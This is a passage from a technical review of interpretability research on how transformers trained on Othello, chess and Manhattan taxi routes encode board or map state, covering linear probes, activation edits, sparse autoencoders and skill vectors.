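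Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. For 91% of intersections, the intersection's direction was closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. Groups of similar directions matched legal turns much better than location, but the network could still distinguish nearly all the intersections. They think the grouping may help, because when the network confuses two intersections with the same turns, its next move is still legal. Grouping by legal moves therefore doesn't rule out a map, but the grouping itself isn't the map's layout.

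### One board code under several sets of rules

If the rules are in the weights and the board is in the residual stream, it should be possible to change one without the other. This can be done in the networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two games at once. In one of the games, NoMidFlip, the legal moves on any given board are the same as in ordinary Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a flanked line. For example, if black flanks three white discs, all three turn black in ordinary Othello, but the middle one stays white in NoMidFlip. The games therefore differ only on lines with three or more flanked discs, which are the same 428 lines that are too long for the decision trees.

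Many transcripts are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the network has to estimate which game it is following. Probes on the first four layers could estimate this no better than a baseline that used only the record of moves, but from the fifth layer on they were about 90% accurate. The information seems to come mostly from the neurons of the fourth layer and from one attention head and the neurons of the fifth.

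The output of the fourth layer's neurons is large on squares where the two games disagree and near zero elsewhere. Chawla and colleagues pushed this circuit towards one game or the other in transcripts that fitted both, then measured the model's predictions on moves that were legal in only one of the games. Ordinary Othello's share of the probability on these moves was 0.48 without a push, 0.68 after a push towards ordinary Othello and 0.01 after a push towards NoMidFlip. Pushing a different head in the fifth layer had no such effect.

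Directions that edit the encoded board in one game also work in the other, so the network has mostly one code for the board and a small circuit that determines which rules apply. This fits a list of propositions that can be used with either set of rules, but it also fits a map, since two games can be played on the same drawn board.

DelFlank, in which a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs, is a better place to look for a map. One neuron per square is enough, since a threshold can test whether at least one neighbour holds such a disc. If the directions for neighbouring squares overlapped, the code would already do part of that test, as in toy code B. Networks trained on both games scored about as well as those trained on one, but they could have done so either by sharing the knowledge of which squares touch or by storing it twice.

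### A step on the street and a step on the board

The taxi study comes closer to testing spatial relations directly. Its routes list turns, such as "N" or "SW", rather than places, so the network has to work out where each turn leads. Beckmann and colleagues replaced the earlier part of the stream with an average over many rides, added the direction for one intersection, and then gave the network a turn. On 76.6% of 8,934 streets, the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection, out of 4,516 candidates. The network could still have memorized each street separately, so a second test matters more here. Beckmann and colleagues fitted one linear probe per turn to predict the next intersection from the stream, then tested the probes at intersections left out of the fitting. The probes were right 89.2% of the time, against 0.03% with shuffled answers, so what "N" does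 at some intersections predicts what it does at others. Latitude and longitude were also easy to read from the directions, but the study did not show that the network uses them.

Othello-GPT receives the name of each square, so it needs to know which square lies below D3 only to find lines. Its vocabulary also has no token for "one row down". The closest equivalent of the first taxi test would use a move that flips a disc. An experimenter would average out the earlier streams, add the directions for "D3 theirs" and "E3 mine" with black to move, and then give the network the move C3. If the network links the three squares, the reading for a flip on D3 should grow more than the readings for other squares, but it should not grow without the direction for E3. The experimenter could repeat this for all 960 lines, although on some of them the outcome would also depend on the discs that are always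 in the centre.

Success would show that the network has the right links, but both a map and a rulebook have those. Leaving some cases out, as in the taxi study, would be more informative. For the code, one could fit a shift on some rows of the board and test it on others. For the rules, one could train a new network on random games after removing every game in which A1 is empty, A2 is theirs and A3 is mine, then test it on positions where only this line makes A1 legal. Li and colleagues left out games with the C5 opening, but every line still occurred in the remaining games.

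If the network stores a separate rule for each line, it would have no rule for the missing line and should give A1 a low probability. If it applies one shared step to the whole board, it should predict A1 about as readily as any other corner move. The result could also fall in between if the code for A1, A2 and A3 overlaps with the code for nearby squares whose lines the network did learn.

### A rulebook, or many local readers of a map

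The evidence on neurons fits a list with a rulebook well. Many neurons respond to named squares in named states, some of their rules are only approximate, and removing the neurons for one line hurts performance on that line more than on another. The model also has room to store every rule. On this reading, the board code only has to encode what is on each square, and the fact that C3, D3 and E3 form a line is spread over the weights of the neurons that test them.

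Defenders of the map view can reply that a machine working in parallel would read a map this way. A person scans a line square by square, and a program might do so in a loop. The Othello transformer has only eight layers, so it checks all the lines at once, with separate neurons for separate places. Someone who looked only at those neurons would find hundreds of local checks and no general procedure, even if one short description covered them all. But that description would be short because of the rules of Othello, and any accurate rulebook would be short for the same reason.

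The reply still doesn't address whether the neurons that read the board encoding use its layout. Suppose each neuron were a detector wired to three particular squares of a drawn board. If someone shuffled the squares and left the wires attached, the detectors would work exactly as before. They would be using the drawing as a list, even though people could read it as a map.

By this standard, the layout of the square directions has to affect what the neurons reading them compute, for instance by letting what the network learned about one line carry over to the next. The neuron studies don't test for that. They make the rulebook the simpler account of how Othello-GPT finds most of its moves, but some layers could still use the overlap between neighbouring squares in ways that descriptions of single neurons would miss.

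## Do chess-trained models encode the board in the same way?

Othello is too simple to show some of the differences between a map and a list. A square has only three states, discs stay where players put them, and the board and the player to move together determine which moves are legal. In chess, a square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Pieces keep their identity as they move, and a square can become empty again, so a network can't determine whether a square is empty by checking whether its name has appeared in the earlier moves. The legal moves also depend on a few facts about earlier play that a diagram of the board doesn't show.

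Players write chess games in a notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", where "Nf3" means that a knight goes to f3. The notation doesn't name the square the knight left. White starts with two knights, so a reader has to know where both stand and how knights move to work out which one moved. Updating a diagram would mean sliding one marker across, while updating a list would mean deleting "a white knight is on g1" and adding "a white knight is on f3". But a transformer works out the board again at every step, as Othello-GPT does, so this difference doesn't have to appear in its activations.

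### Karvonen's networks

Most later work on chess transformers builds on a 2024 study. Before that, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested a network by prompting alone in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They gave it a game record followed by the letter for a piece type, such as "N" for knight. After training on 200,000 games, at least 99.6% of the squares it named held a movable piece of that type.

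Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked inside the network. Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, each with a residual stream of 512 numbers. They read the notation one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32, so "f3" reaches them as "f" and then "3". These are the main results, with Stockfish standing for a strong chess program set to its weakest level:

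| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 25 million | 50 million |
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against Stockfish | 46% | 64% |
| Squares read correctly by linear probes | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| The same, on random weights | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Moves legal on an edited board, without the edit | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| The same, with the edit | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Players sorted correctly into strong and weak | 88.6% | 90.5% |
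| The same, on random weights | 70.2% | 69.3% |

The probes classify each square into the 13 states. They are most accurate after layer 6 in the smaller network and after layer 12 in the larger one, where accuracy is slightly higher. As in Othello, a probe on a network with random weights does fairly well, mainly because many squares are empty.

In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe vector for that piece on its square (for example, "my pawn on c2") from the residual stream, leaving the transcript unchanged. Without the edit, only about 41% of the network's moves were legal on the board with that piece removed, because the network often moved that piece.

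This test is weaker than the Othello tests, in which new moves had to become legal, because a network could do well on it just by not moving the missing piece. But 92.0% of the edited 16-layer network's moves were legal on the altered board, and only 85.4% were legal on the original. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to the vacated square. The edits also had side effects. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the network's other pawns became harder to read.

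As in Othello-GPT, editing a single layer worked best in the middle of the network. In the smaller chess network, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board after a middle-layer edit. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, about the same as no edit.

### Mine and theirs, or white and black?

Karvonen adopted player-relative labels from Nanda and colleagues' work on Othello, but did not test whether they suit chess better than colour labels. One set of 64 probes covered White's turns and another covered Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so using "white" and "black" instead would not change the 99.6% accuracy. A comparison would train one set of probes on both players' turns, once with each kind of label, which is how the Othello studies found the difference.

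The same limit applies to Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They also read the board only at the full stop before White's move, where "mine" and "white" coincide. They report that probes for white and black failed in the earlier chess study, but that study contains no such result.

The nearest thing to the missing test comes from Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess networks with 12 layers each, on human games, computer games and random legal games. One set of linear probes then read the board after both players' moves, using fixed labels for white and black. These are the results for three networks trained only to predict the next token:

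| Training games | All squares | Squares with a piece |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| 8 million by chess programs | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 97.0% | 91.8% |

The last column also counts squares where the probe wrongly predicts a piece. In Othello, a linear probe with fixed colours does little better than chance on discs. These chess probes do far better, although they must identify the kind of piece as well as its colour. Some of their success may come from habits of play, since a knight on f3 is usually white. Random games should weaken such habits, yet accuracy on them is still 88%.

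Absolute colour therefore seems to be largely readable from chess networks. This doesn't rule out player-relative labels, which Balogh and Jelasity didn't try on the same networks and which might score higher. When they trained the probe together with the network, fixed colours reached nearly 100% on the larger datasets, but this shows only that training can produce such an encoding, not that a network develops it by itself.

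Chess gives a network a reason to track absolute colour that Othello doesn't. White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down, so the moves of "my pawn on e4" depend on which colour is playing. A network could avoid this dependence by flipping the board as well as the ownership labels, so that "forward" is always the same direction. Karvonen and colleagues found one feature that fits this idea. It is active when the opponent has a knight on e7 with White to move, or on e2 with Black to move. They suggest it represents an enemy knight one row in front of the enemy's back row.

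This would be a stronger kind of player-relative encoding than the one in Othello-GPT, where the code for D3 is the same for both players. Flipping the board is a spatial operation, so a network that did it for every piece would have a code that relates each square to its mirror image. One feature, interpreted by looking at examples, is not enough to establish that a network does this. But it suggests that comparing f3 on White's turns with f3 on Black's may be comparing the wrong squares, and that experimenters should also try f6 on Black's turns.

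*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) used player-relative labels on both players' turns in draughts. Its probes classified about 87% of squares correctly, compared with about 76% for random weights. The study included no other labels and no edits.

### Boards that are right and moves that are wrong

Balogh and Jelasity doubt that the network's predicted moves depend much on the board their probes decode. They had adversaries play legal moves against each network, trying to provoke an illegal reply or a wrongly timed end to the game. One adversary chose the moves that most increased the network's probability of an illegal reply, and another chose the moves that most increased the probe's error about the board. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the first succeeded in 97% of games and the second in 54%. If the network's moves depended on the decoded board, one would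 expect the second adversary to succeed more often.

They also compared the direction in activation space that would most change the error in the predicted move with the one that would most change the error in the decoded board. The two were nearly at right angles in all 24 networks. But both directions came from the last layer, where Karvonen's edits no longer worked either. By then the network may have finished using the board, so the result is weak evidence about the middle layers.

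Another of their results is harder to explain away. When the adversary that targeted the board provoked an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the board the probe decoded as well. For the same random-games network, this was true of 86% of the illegal moves. A collection of local rules with gaps would produce such errors, but so would a process that reads a map imperfectly.

### What single features stand for

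Unlike probes for single squares, sparse autoencoders don't impose a list of 64 answers, because the researcher doesn't specify the features in advance. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 of them on a chess network and as many on Othello-GPT, in both cases on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

They scored the results in two ways. For board reconstruction, a feature counts as a sign of a fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", if the fact holds at least 95% of the time when the feature is active. The score measures how much of the board one can recover from such features. Coverage measures how well the best single feature matches each fact. Both are F1 scores, so 1 is perfect:

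| | Autoencoder, random weights | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An appendix to the same paper gives lower chess figures for the best autoencoder, 0.41 and 0.67. The researchers left out chess pieces still on their starting squares because an autoencoder trained after the first layer, where the network has hardly begun to track the board, scored 0.52 with those pieces and 0.01 without them.

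The gap between the two scores shows that single features usually don't stand for the state of one square. The features together are enough to recover most of the board, but for a typical fact, no single feature is active exactly when the fact is true. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many features stand for a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. When such a feature is active, both facts hold, but the knight can also be on f3 when the pawn isn't on e4.

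These combined features are weak evidence against a list of separate facts. Training penalises an autoencoder for having many features active at once, and a chess position can contain 32 pieces. One feature for a common pair of pieces incurs a smaller penalty than two features, so the method would tend to produce combined features even if the network stored each fact separately. A list of propositions can also represent configurations, since a sentence can join two facts with "and".

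Features that don't depend on location are more relevant to the question of format. One such feature is active when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are. A map reader could apply the rule "in the same row or column with nothing between" anywhere on the board, and if the network did the same, we would expect a feature like this. The feature could equally be the sum of many detectors, each for particular squares. The network also seems to represent such relations poorly. Linear probes scored 0.67 at detecting pins (pieces that can't move without exposing their king) and 0.68 at detecting forks (double attacks), and the best single features scored 0.33 and 0.38.

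### Facts that a diagram leaves out

The games "1.e4 d6 2.e5 d5" and "1.e3 Nf6 2.e4 Ng8 3.e5 d5" end with the same pieces on the same squares and White to move, and the last move in both is written "d5". In the second game, Black's pawn has just advanced two squares and landed beside White's, so White may capture it *en passant*, as if it had advanced only one. White may not do so in the first game, because Black's pawn moved one square at a time.

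Castling, a joint move of king and rook, similarly depends on history, because a player loses the right to castle with a rook once the king or that rook has moved, even if the piece returns. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, describe a full chess position with 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the side to move, castling rights, *en passant* and two move counters. They train networks to output these labels directly, so their results don't show what a network trained only to predict moves would encode.

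Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes for some of these facts on the Lichess network:

| Fact | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| An *en passant* capture is available | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The castling score is weak evidence that the network tracks something a diagram doesn't show. Players usually lose the right to castle by castling, which the notation marks with its own symbol, and a random network can pass on traces of that symbol and of the move number. The *en passant* score is much stronger evidence. The best single autoencoder feature for *en passant* scored 0.90, so this is also one of the few facts that nearly has its own feature.

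Someone who thinks the code is only a map could add markers to the map. A mark on d6 could mean "a pawn may capture here *en passant*", and a rook that may still castle could have a different symbol from one that may not. This works because each of these facts concerns particular squares. But the layout of the board doesn't determine what the marks mean. Someone has to decide that, as with the stripes on a map in Camp's example. A list could include these facts without special markers, by adding sentences such as "White may castle".

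Player skill isn't a property of any one square. Karvonen trained a probe on turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players with Elo ratings (a numerical measure of playing strength) below 1550 from those above 2050. Its accuracy peaked in the last layer, after the network had computed the board state. Karvonen then made a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong players.

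The network uses this information. Adding the vector in games that began with 20 random moves raised the larger network's score against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%, while subtracting it in ordinary games lowered the score from 69.6% to 11.9%. The random moves probably make the players look weak, so the network predicts weak moves. Consistent with this, Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) likewise describes chess language models as adapting to the quality of the moves in the record.

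So the residual stream of a chess network contains more than a map of the board. The part encoding the pieces could still be a map, since printed chess diagrams also have captions such as "White to move". Skill is easier to describe as a quantity than as a proposition, because it comes in degrees and an experimenter can add more or less of the same vector.

Nobody seems to have edited castling rights or *en passant*. One could take a position where castling is legal, remove the direction for that castling right, and check whether the probability of castling falls while the probabilities of other king and rook moves stay the same. If so, the network would use the castling right, which a board diagram doesn't show, separately from the king and rook.

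### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured whether the directions for chess squares mirror the board's layout. Karvonen's pictures of the decoded board look like a chessboard because Karvonen placed each probe's output on the corresponding square.

Chess would be a good game for this measurement because the directions can't all be independent. There are 736 possible pairs of a piece and a square, leaving out pawns on the first and last rows, where they never stand. Karvonen's networks have only 512 dimensions, so some of the 736 directions must be weighted sums of others. Probes can still read the board, presumably because at most 32 pieces are on it at once. Some directions have to overlap, and the overlap could follow the layout of the board, the kind of piece, or how often pieces appear together.

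Flips may produce the grid in Othello. Chess has no flips, but it has other regularities, such as pawns staying on their column unless they capture. A network that reads "e4" and "e5" one character at a time receives the same letter for both, so the directions for the two squares might also be similar because of the spelling.

The networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained avoid the spelling problem because each square's name is a single token. Those trained on random games also avoid the effects of strategy. The networks are public, so someone could fit Lee and colleagues' tensor product probe to them, with 13 states instead of three, and compare the result with a control made of random vectors. If nearby squares still had similar codes, much more similar than in the control, it would be harder to attribute the grid in Othello-GPT to flipping discs.
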